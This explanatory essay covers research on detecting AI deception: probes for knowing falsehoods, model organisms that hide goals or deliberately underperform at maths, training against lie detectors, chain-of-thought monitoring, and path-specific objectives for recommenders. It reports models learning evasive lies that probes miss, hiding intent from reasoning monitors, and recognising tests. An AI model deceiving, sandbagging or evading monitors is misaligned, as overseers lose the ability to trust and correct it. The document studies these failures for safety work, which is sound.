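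If the training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, both reporters fit them perfectly. The developer can't add the bottom row with the right label unless someone discovers the burglar's trick. If a motion sensor, for example, reveals it, the imitating reporter can learn to predict what a person who also has the sensor would say, but it will still be wrong when the burglar fools the sensor too. So the developer gets the wrong answer in just those cases where people are mistaken and she most needs the system's knowledge.

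Whether training would produce an imitating reporter or a translating one depends partly on which is easier to learn, and nobody knows which is easier in general. An imitating reporter needs a model of how people draw conclusions from what they see, which a capable system may already have. A translating reporter needs a way to match the system's representation of the world to ours, and no one has written down how to do that.

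The match could be difficult to find because the system may not divide up the world as people do. A person thinks of a bag as containing some number of objects. A system might instead represent many small parts that can join and separate, with no fixed number of objects. It might classify plants without having a group that corresponds to "tree". People could probably still ask about cats and trees, since the system must predict how people will use those words. It is less clear how they could ask about something they have no concept of. If a system understood diseases and its users did not, the users could ask whether Alice was coughing, but they wouldn't know to ask about bacteria.

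One proposed way to tell the reporters apart is to compare their answers in situations that differ slightly. If the burglar's recording flickers, a person will notice something odd, and the imitating reporter will stop saying that the cat is there. If the recording plays smoothly, the imitating reporter will again say that the cat is there, though hardly anything about the room has changed. The translating reporter will say in both cases that the cat is not there. But in a real system, the developer would have to identify which internal states represent slightly different situations, which already requires some understanding of how the system represents the world.

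### A large collection of known falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a paper from October 2026, take a more practical approach. They train probes on an unusually large and varied collection of falsehoods where the label is easy to establish, then test whether the probes work where it isn't. Their target is a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. (It counts even if it happens to be true.) They say that a model believes a claim if any one of these holds:

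1. The conversation contains clear evidence for the claim, such as a test result showing that a program failed.
2. The model reliably states the claim when asked neutrally, but contradicts it under a pressure or incentive that its training would lead one to expect to have this effect.
3. The model did well in training on data where doing well required it to take the claim to be true.

These rules are for labelling examples and don't define belief. The neutral question has the weaknesses described in the previous section, and the training criterion works only if researchers can show that a reflex wouldn't have done as well. The evidence criterion is the easiest to apply, because anyone can read the conversation. If an assistant sees a program fail and then says it passed, the label is the same whichever model was speaking. The researchers call such falsehoods contextual, and they call a falsehood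 introspective if the transcript alone isn't enough to identify it, as when a model denies having a hidden goal.

The training data, called FIBS, consist of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. About three quarters come from existing collections, including MASK, with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the original answer and the follow-up may be honest or deceptive, so a probe can't succeed just by learning that "yes" means a lie. Another 18 percent come from families in which models played deception games, lied under pressure or instruction, or continued conversations in which the assistant had already misbehaved. The rest cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting what a tool told it. Another language model that checked the labels disagreed with an estimated 0.74 percent of them.

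The researchers also used more elaborate probes. The largest, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads activations from six layers and from every token in the last exchange. In the main tests, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They then used the difference between the probe's two scores, so that a conversation would not score high just because the probe gives high scores to all of it, perhaps because of its topic.

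### The same denial from two models

In one test, two model organisms both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them was lying. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so nobody could tell from the transcripts which denial was the lie. The axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUC of 99.5 percent.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing would give an AUC of 50 percent. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest statements score 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75 percent.

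A developer can't tell from an AUC where to set the threshold between lies and honest answers. At the threshold the researchers used, the probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. These rates are impressive, but if lies were rare, a flag would not justify much confidence that a particular denial was a lie. If 100 denials out of 10,000 were lies, the probe would catch 94 of them and flag 297 honest denials, so only about a quarter of the flagged denials would be lies.

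The two models have different weights, so their activations would differ even if neither was lying. But the researchers trained the probe on contextual falsehoods, not to tell these two models apart, so it would be a coincidence if an unrelated difference gave the lying model the higher scores. They also compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. This removes the difference in weights, though a probe might then respond to whether training had covered the topic. Good results on both tests would be harder to attribute to something other than lying.

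The single-model tests covered eight organisms, all based on Qwen3.6-27B. Seven of them, including the models that hide a belief about the user's gender, came from the study by Cooney and colleagues.

| Organism | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight | 90.4% to 99.7% |
| Hides a belief that the user is male | 83% |
| Hides a belief that the user is female | 81% |
| Deliberately does badly at maths in English | 63% |

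Cooney and colleagues found that probes did poorly on models trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. One probe was trained to separate a model's activations under instructions to be honest from those under instructions to deceive. Its median score fell from 0.85 on models told to lie to 0.52 on models trained to lie. Another probe, trained on replies to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Training the models to lie seems to have caused the second drop, because that probe scored 0.85 on models that had only been told to keep the user's gender secret.

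Some of the gap between the two studies comes from how they measured success. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, both probes had a median AUC of 75 percent, so they ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but their thresholds were in the wrong place. The axial probe's median AUC was 90.8 percent. That is an improvement, but a smaller one than comparing 0.52 with 99.5 percent would suggest, and the two studies used different selections of questions and answers. Thresholds also mattered in an earlier study, which reported that its probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of innocent text. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in how that study's code set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2 percent.

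### When the probe and the label disagree

The result for the organism that does badly at maths is the hardest to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right and the label wrong, because the model may not believe it has this goal when someone merely asks about it. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUC rose from 63 to 93 percent, which fits their explanation. But Cooney and colleagues had found that this kind of organism reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of unfamiliar maths problems, which was their strongest evidence for any hidden belief. Perhaps the model has the belief when solving a problem but not when discussing itself. However, the added example also puts evidence of the behaviour in the conversation, so the probe may have succeeded only because the case became more like the probe's training data.

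If researchers can explain every failure of a probe by saying that the model lacked the belief, no result would count against the probe. They need evidence of the belief that is independent of the probe, and such evidence is scarce for introspective falsehoods.

A model organism that the researchers built themselves raises a similar question. When its instructions describe the user as a business customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, an invented cloud company, and denies doing so. When they describe the user as being on the free plan, it behaves normally. The probe caught 94 percent of its false denials to business customers, with 2 percent false alarms. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-plan persona might "believe" it has no hidden goal. In a sense this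 reading is correct, since nothing in that conversation would trigger the behaviour. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would not discover that it steers business customers towards Bird Labs.

### How much a probe adds to asking

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran two further tests without specially trained model organisms. In one, they chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that led it to switch answers. In the other, they asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions. For all but the smallest model, every type of probe separated the answers a judge rated most deceptive from those rated fully truthful with an AUC of at least 98 percent. The models also gave some truthful answers, which suggests that they had the facts. A probe could still be reacting to the style of an official position,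 since nobody checked what a model believed each time it answered.

The researchers compared the probes with simply asking the model whether it had been truthful and measuring how likely it was to answer "no". Even when a model answers "yes", it may give "no" a higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer. On the eight organisms, this self-report had a median AUC of 91.3 percent, about the same as the axial probe's 90.8. Anthropic reported a similar pattern in 2025. Asking models to classify their own statements gave an average AUC of 0.82, even though the test included lies that the models had learned through training. Anthropic's best technique reached 0.88.

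Reading a model's activations hasn't yet revealed much about hidden goals that careful questioning would miss. This may be because the model organisms learned to deny a goal but not to stay consistent under further questioning. If a model learned to cover up its lies more thoroughly, questioning might fail while a probe still worked. The probe might fail too, particularly if training had rewarded the model for evading one.

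The data are another limitation. Apart from one family based on more natural conversations, FIBS consists of fairly simple evaluations or situations unlike those in which companies use their most capable models. Nearly all the transcripts come from models other than the one whose activations the probe reads, and only 5.5 percent include reasoning. The tests with hidden goals are also artificial, because researchers gave the models those goals. Still, the probes transferred from this material to realistic simulations of agents at work, where the best probes slightly outperformed language models that monitored the agents' actions.

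A probe that detects statements a model knows are false also has nothing to detect when the model misleads using only true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three openly available models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they don't try to detect misleading truths or an intention to deceive.

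### Does a belief have to be somewhere in particular?

Work on probes often assumes that if a model believes something, some part of its activations represents that belief. The forum post *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* questions this assumption. It distinguishes intentional descriptions, such as "the model believes it is raining", from algorithmic ones, which explain how the model computes its output. In the simplest case, one internal variable corresponds to one intentional state. Researchers have found something like this for refusals, where a single direction in the activations reliably makes a model refuse a request. But the two descriptions could also be related in other ways.

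A belief might consist of several simpler states, each in a different place. The model might also store the same fact more than once and use different copies for different phrasings of a question. A probe that read one copy would then work on some phrasings and fail on others, much as the early probes failed on negations.

A more difficult possibility is that a belief exists only in how a process runs. Suppose a chess program searches through possible continuations and then moves its knight instead of its rook. We can say it knows that the knight move is better, but there may be no single fact about its algorithm that records this. The post also mentions the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to simple rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, although none of the rules refers to gliders. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a related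 point using the example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organised, so the visitor won't find it in another building.

A probe that reads many layers and tokens might still detect a belief that is spread out among them, just as someone who watched enough of the grid could easily learn to spot a glider. Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger probes did consistently better than their simpler ones on the multiple-choice questions. On the political questions, the simpler probes did nearly as well, as one would expect if some beliefs have a fairly simple trace.

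But a probe can detect a trace without finding the belief, because it may extract information from a model that the model itself never puts together. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing whatever he says, but he doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares. Ruling out this possibility for a probe takes an intervention like the one in the umbrella example, and researchers may not know what to change if the belief is spread across many places or exists only during a search.

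## Does a measure of belief still work once a system is trained on it?

A developer with a probe that catches most of a model's lies could use it only for testing, or she could also use it in training by lowering the model's reward whenever the probe flags an answer. The model might then become more honest, or it might learn to tell lies that the probe misses. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, gives a reason to expect evasion.

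### Picking the highest score

Choosing the best of many scores can cause trouble even if nobody trains anything on them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of an assistant and wants the most honest one. Each has a true level of honesty, and a test gives it a score:

score = true quality + error.

Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The test is accurate on average because its errors cancel out across all versions. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the best score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

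Honesty and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. We should therefore expect only about 2.3 of the winner's score to be honesty and the other 2.3 to be error.

| Versions tested | Best score | Expected quality of the version with that score | Quality of the version that is really best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
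| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Selection still helps here, because a version with a quality of 2.3 is far more honest than average. But the developer will think it is twice as good as it is, and her overestimate grows with the number of versions she tries.

Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose one version in a hundred has a quirk, unrelated to honesty, that adds 10 points to its score. About ten of 1,000 versions will have it, and one of those will almost certainly get the top score. The developer is in effect choosing from only those ten, so the winner's expected quality falls from 2.3 to about 1.1. If she had first checked the test on 50 versions, she would more likely than not have seen no sign of the problem.

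### Why training is harder on a measure

Selection can only exploit errors that some candidate already has, but training changes the candidates. A model produces responses, becomes more likely to give those that scored well, and then produces variations on them. A kind of lie that gets past the detector may begin as one response in a million and become the model's usual answer. The detector's accuracy on the original responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on the new ones. Human feedback becomes inflated in the same way, with an evaluator's impression in place of the detector.

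The model doesn't need to intend any of this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known program that earned rewards for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A model that earns rewards for passing a lie detector could similarly learn something that coincides with honesty only in training.

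### Training on a listener's estimated beliefs

One experiment used the listener's beliefs as the target. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, had pairs of language models hold conversations in which one might mislead the other, such as a seller persuading a buyer to come and see a house. Another language model estimated what the listener believed about a list of facts. The researchers defined belief misalignment as

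misalignment = (distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) / number of messages from the speaker,

where the distance is the sum, over all the facts, of the gap between the listener's belief and the truth (1 if the fact holds and 0 if it doesn't).

Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and the buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 that it has each feature. Her distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The seller then sends two messages.

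| What the seller claims | Credence in a garage | Credence in a garden | Distance at the end | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no garage | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| There is a garage | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| There is a garage and a garden | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |

An earlier measure added up all changes in the listener's beliefs, so it counted learning the truth as deception. Belief misalignment avoids this mistake, but it lets a true statement about the garden cancel out a lie about the garage, as the last row of the table shows. A seller whose reward also depended on getting people to visit could offset a useful lie by volunteering some harmless facts. The measure also gives zero to a seller who notices that the buyer is mistaken and says nothing.

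Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with these ratings, compared with 0.74 for the earlier measure and 0.61 for a count of false statements. This is good agreement, but in the example with 1,000 assistants, score and quality have a correlation of 0.71, and half of the winning score was still error. The ratings are also onlookers' opinions about deception, not records of what any listener believed.

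The researchers then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to play the seller with lower misalignment, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Misalignment | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before this training | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| The standard version of Llama 8B, trained to follow instructions | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Trained on a filtered set of conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to reduce misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

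The fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is the 77.6 percent reduction that Abdulhai and colleagues report. The percentage depends on where the rescaling puts zero, because the original measure can be negative. They say that the training did not significantly reduce performance, though average success fell by about a quarter. Telling a model to be truthful was much less reliable, with one larger model scoring 0.33 and another 0.75.

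But the same measure provided both the training reward and the final score, so we would expect a low score whether the seller had become more honest or had learned to exploit errors in the estimated beliefs. The measure's agreement with human ratings can't settle which happened, because it comes from conversations that nobody had optimised against the measure. A better test would be to have people rate the trained seller's conversations, or to let the seller talk to real buyers and then ask them whether the house has a garage.

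Real buyers may also react differently from the simulated one. The simulated buyer had no instructions to suspect the seller, while many people discount what an estate agent tells them. A person might take silence about a garage to mean that there isn't one, or misread a sentence that a language model understands correctly. The developer must also already know the truth to use this measure, as with a reward for correct answers.

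### Training with a lie detector

The other experiment used a probe that reads a model's activations. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a collection of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. An answer counts as deceptive if the background facts directly contradict it.

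They imagined a developer who can afford only a few careful evaluators. The others prefer a deceptive answer unless someone alerts them to it. The procedure was:

1. Train the detector on the 5 percent of examples that careful evaluators have labelled.
2. Run it on the rest, and send any answer it flags to a careful evaluator.
3. Train the model on the resulting preferences.

A formula stood in for the evaluators. It valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie that the detector caught at −1 and a lie that it missed at 2. If the detector catches a share d of lies, then a lie is worth on average

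2 × (1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

This is less than 1 whenever d is above one third, so even a mediocre detector makes honesty a better policy than telling typical lies. But a lie that the detector always misses is worth 2, however accurate the detector is on other lies, so the best policy is still to lie if the model can find such lies.

Cundy and Gleave trained some models by having them generate several answers to each question and learn which received the highest reward. They trained others only on the fixed pairs of answers. These are three of the results.

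| How the model learned | Lies that the detector caught during labelling | Average value of a typical lie | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying its own answers | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| Trying its own answers | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| From fixed pairs | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

With the weaker detector, a typical lie was worth much less than the truth, but the model still learned to lie nearly all the time, and nearly all its lies went undetected. Among models trained on answers they generated themselves, the rate of deceptive answers jumped to more than 85 percent once the detector caught fewer than about three quarters of lies. Among models trained on fixed pairs of answers, the rate rose gradually and stayed below 25 percent for realistic detectors.

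A third condition was how far training let the model move from its starting point. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the model's answers become less like those of an earlier version. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies about 90 percent of the time, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 percent of lies.

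So training on a lie detector can make a model honest, and Goodhart's law is too pessimistic as a general rule. Cundy and Gleave also cite earlier work in which Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman made a model less sycophantic by using a probe to help choose among its answers. But the honest models in Cundy and Gleave's experiments seem to have been honest because they failed to find the lies that would have earned the most reward. When the training process had more accurate information about how much reward each answer earned, models generally lied more. A more capable model might find those lies without that help. But detectors also tend to improve as models grow, and Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend across three small models, so it is hard to predict what would happen with a large one. They add that developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker penalties for moving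 away from the starting model.

The detector in these tests always read the original model's activations, even when evaluating the trained model's answers, so the results don't show whether a model would learn to change its own activations if the detector read those instead. The tests also didn't measure how useful the answers were, so they can't show how much honesty would reduce usefulness.

### Training on a measure or keeping it for tests

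The case for training on a measure is that finding a fault doesn't fix it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of reviewers grades AI companies, reports doubts about relying on interpretability and on reading models' reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". Training on a detector may also cost much less than paying careful evaluators to check everything.

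The case for keeping the measure out of training is that a developer needs a way to check whether training worked. Suppose that one training run in five produces a model that lies, and that a test rejects 90 percent of lying models and 10 percent of honest ones. If the developer starts again after each rejection, then out of every 100 runs, 72 honest models and 2 lying ones will pass. About 97 percent of the models she accepts will be honest, but she will have discarded about a quarter of her runs. Now suppose she instead trains every model on the test until they all pass. The test no longer rejects anything, so she does better only if the training itself cuts the share of lying models from 20 percent to below 3 percent, and she has no way to tell whether it did.

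Developers can train a model on one measure of belief and still check it if they have a second measure. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If both are probes trained on the same set of lies, a model that evades one may well evade the other.

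A measure used only for testing can also become less reliable. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to a report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI hopes to train new models from the same base. Rejecting one model is very mild selection, like choosing the better of two assistants, but a company that kept adjusting its training until a model passed would gradually optimise for the test. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which OpenAI says has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

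### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The measure that developers most often try to keep out of training is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning may contain information that training rewards the model for leaving out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. If training also rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, that information might disappear while the misbehaviour continued. OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for thinking about cheating did not stop all the cheating and could lead the model to hide its intent. The company therefore advised against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning of advanced models, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

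OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning follow this advice. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Because the graders can score answers and actions without seeing the reasoning, OpenAI can use the reasoning as separate evidence of what the model was trying to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it evaluates how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and again before deployment.

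Companies have found the rule hard to keep. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* how a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI later discovered that graders had seen the reasoning during part of the training of several of its models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they had seen it in about 1.5 percent of the transcripts from the affected runs. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

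Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees, and gives an example of what the evidence could miss. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected transcripts, and the grader penalizes only those transcripts. Training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing its reasoning on anything else. A general score for how easy the model is to monitor would then stay the same, even though the most important information would be gone. The reviewer thought it unlikely that the accident had caused this kind of suppression, and put the probability at roughly 3 percent.

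Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to protect it. The same review points out that rewarding answers can also change how a model reasons, and that a new model may pick up misleading reasoning habits by training on older models' outputs. Either could have a larger effect than a small accident. However, OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor.

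Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. But Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors don't have the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

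## Can an objective be safe if the belief is never observed?

A designer could try to remove a system's incentive to change people's beliefs instead of measuring those beliefs. If a news app gains nothing by altering its readers' political views, its designer may not need to decide which views are good or check what anyone believes. Farquhar and colleagues worked out how to train a system this way in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, the paper that treats users' preferences as "delicate" state.

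### What makes something delicate

The paper calls delicate state "subtle", because it is hard to write a reward for, and "manipulable", because deliberate influence can easily do harm. Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why something might be subtle:

- It may have no proper ranking from better to worse, or it may be wrong to write one down, as with political views.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it correctly.
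- The system may be able to disable the reward. If it can rewrite the program that computes its reward, the new version may not penalise it for having done so.
- The law may forbid the reward. A trading program that deliberately moved a share price could be committing market manipulation.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

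Removing a system's incentive to influence something makes the system safe only if that thing is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. The paper compares a stable thing to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. That seems plausible for an occasional conversation, but less so for an app that someone uses for hours every day. There is no general way to prove that something is stable, although one bad outcome is enough to show that it isn't.

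### Finding an incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find incentives, which a designer must do before removing them. A diagram has nodes for the system's decision, its reward and every other quantity that matters, with arrows showing what directly affects what. For example, an arrow from "opinions" to "clicks" means that a user's opinions directly affect what she clicks on.

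In one of their examples, a recommender chooses posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks in turn:

posts → opinions → clicks.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can raise its reward by influencing that variable. This is possible only if the arrows lead from the agent's decision to the variable and on to its reward. The recommender may therefore have a control incentive over the user's opinions. It can't have one over the opinions she held before she saw any posts, because no arrow leads from the posts to those opinions. It also can't have one over her opinion of the weather if that opinion doesn't affect her clicks, even if the posts change it.

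Everitt and colleagues prove that without such a path, an agent never has a control incentive, whatever the numbers are. They also prove that for any diagram with such a path, some set of numbers produces a control incentive. So a designer can rule out an incentive without measuring anyone's opinions, but has to know which arrows belong in the diagram. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

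An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. A recommender can show a calm user either cookery posts, which leave her calm, or politics posts, which make her angry. Her chance of clicking depends on both the posts and her mood.

| | If she is calm | If she is angry |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery posts | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Politics posts | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Recommending cookery posts earns a reward of 0.5 and recommending politics posts earns 0.8, so ordinary training favours politics. But if the user saw the politics posts and stayed as calm as cookery would have left her, they would earn only 0.3. The recommender has a control incentive over her mood because its best choice would earn a different reward if her mood were what another choice would have produced.

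### Leaving out the effect on the person

A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the delicate state. To calculate it, the designer chooses a default action and works out what the delicate state would have been if the system had taken it. The effect that counts is

(return from the action, with the delicate state as it would be under the default) − (return from the default).

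The return from the default is the same whichever action the system is considering, so subtracting it doesn't affect which action comes out best. The designer can therefore drop it and train the system to maximise

return from the action, with the delicate state as it would be under the default.

If cookery is the default, the calculation treats the user as calm whatever the recommender shows her. Cookery then scores 0.5 and politics 0.3, so the recommender chooses cookery. The calculation includes no preference for calm over anger. The recommender has no control incentive over her mood, because its choice no longer affects the mood used to calculate its reward.

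When a system acts many times, the calculation must also leave out indirect influence. Otherwise the recommender could make the user angry by first upsetting her friends. Farquhar and colleagues therefore remove every later arrow into the delicate state, from the system's actions and from the rest of the world that those actions affect.

The choice of default can change the result. If politics were the default, the user would count as angry, and politics would score 0.8 to cookery's 0.4. The recommender would still have no incentive to make her angry, but it would show her posts that make her angry.

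The paper suggests three ways of estimating what would have happened under the default.

| Method | What the delicate state is set to | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become if a trusted policy chose the actions | A good simulation of the system and the people it affects |
| State baseline | What it would become under an assumed rule for how it changes | Knowledge of how it usually changes |
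| Fixed state | What it is at the start | A record of it, and reason to expect little change |

The paper presents the policy baseline as the most principled method and the other two as useful shortcuts. With any of the three, the incentive will return if the estimate depends on the system's action, even indirectly.

### A person on the path

The paper's simplest example is a robot-like agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A short path leads there, but someone is standing on it. The agent can either take a long path or push the person into a river.

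| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1, and the task ends | Reward of 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river | Nothing more happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way and takes the short path, for a return of 10. If we also count the harm to the person as −11, the true return is −1. Suppose we instead treat the person's position as delicate and fix it at "on the path" in the agent's calculation. Barging no longer clears the way in that calculation, so the short path earns nothing. The agent takes the long path and does no harm, so its return is 1 whether or not we count harm.

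A penalty for barging would work just as well in this case, but Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be. Their agent behaves well without being told that the river is worse than the path.

The agent still responds to where the person really is. When the researchers made it choose at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then deliberately took the short path. Its average return was 1.43, or 0.9 after counting the harm. The researchers think this behavior is often what we want, since the agent takes advantage of a change it had no incentive to cause. But it also has no incentive to pull the person out of the river.

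Suppose a route planner's objective leaves out any effect its actions have by changing the driver's beliefs. The planner then gains nothing by convincing her that a closed bridge is open, but it also gains nothing by correcting her if she already thinks so. A designer who wants the planner to correct her will need another rule or reward, which will probably have to refer to what she believes.

### Preferences that drift anyway

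Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article return more often, and all users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The recommenders learn to predict clicks, and training periodically replaces the least successful ones with copies of the most successful. This favours recommenders whose users have become more predictable.

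The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, on the assumption that a recommender may try to win loyalty by providing a good service. When the training compared recommenders, it then scored them as though users had the default preferences. The researchers tried all three ways of estimating these:

- For the policy baseline, they simulated how preferences would have changed under random recommendations.
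- For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more of a favourite at every step.
- For the fixed state, they used the preferences that users had at the start.

All three reduced preference drift by similar amounts, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The recommenders stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

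But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, since users come to like what they see. Accurate recommendations cause more, because they repeatedly show people the same few topics. A recommender can therefore narrow someone's tastes by recommending accurately, even if it has no incentive to change them. In the paper's terms, these preferences are not stable.

Krueger and colleagues had instead proposed repeatedly moving recommenders to new groups of users so that no recommender would benefit from the changes it caused. This slowed learning at first, so users' preferences drifted less. Later the recommenders became more accurate than before, and preferences drifted more.

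Beliefs could shift in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise the user would still choose that content because it is interesting. So the method removes one reason for changing people, but a designer who cares about the result still has to check whether people's beliefs have changed.

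The simulation can't show how large this problem is for real people, because it assumes that exposure increases interest. The researchers also say they don't know what the right preferences would have been, so they could measure how far preferences moved but not whether the remaining movement was harmful.

### What the designer still has to know

In a simulation, researchers can calculate what users would have preferred if they had been shown random recommendations. With real people, a designer has to estimate this, and experiments can't fully determine it when effects build up over several steps.

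A single step is easier because the designer can show politics posts to calm users and record whether they click. But suppose good recommendations lead someone to open an app every day instead of once a week. She now has more chances to click, and the designer wants to count the extra clicks that result. She also sees more posts, which change her preferences, and the designer wants to exclude the clicks caused by that change. Computing the objective therefore requires knowing how often she would click if she opened the app every day but had the preferences she would have developed by opening it once a week. She can't open it both daily and weekly, so no experiment on her or on people like her can reveal this without further assumptions.

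Farquhar and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that these multi-step effects cannot be identified from experiments. More data would not help, just as watching an agent for longer doesn't separate its beliefs from its rewards. Extra assumptions can make the effects identifiable, and these are easy to justify in a simulation because the designers wrote its rules. For real people, milder assumptions may at least bound the effects.

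A wrong estimate doesn't bring back the control incentive, as long as the system can't affect the estimate. This is an advantage over using a probe's score as a reward, since a system may learn to change the score. But a wrong estimate can still lead to a bad choice. In the cookery example, suppose most of the designer's data come from people whom politics posts have already made angry. She might conclude that a calm user would click on politics posts 60 percent of the time, when the true rate is 30 percent. The recommender would then choose politics, and the user would become angry as a side effect.

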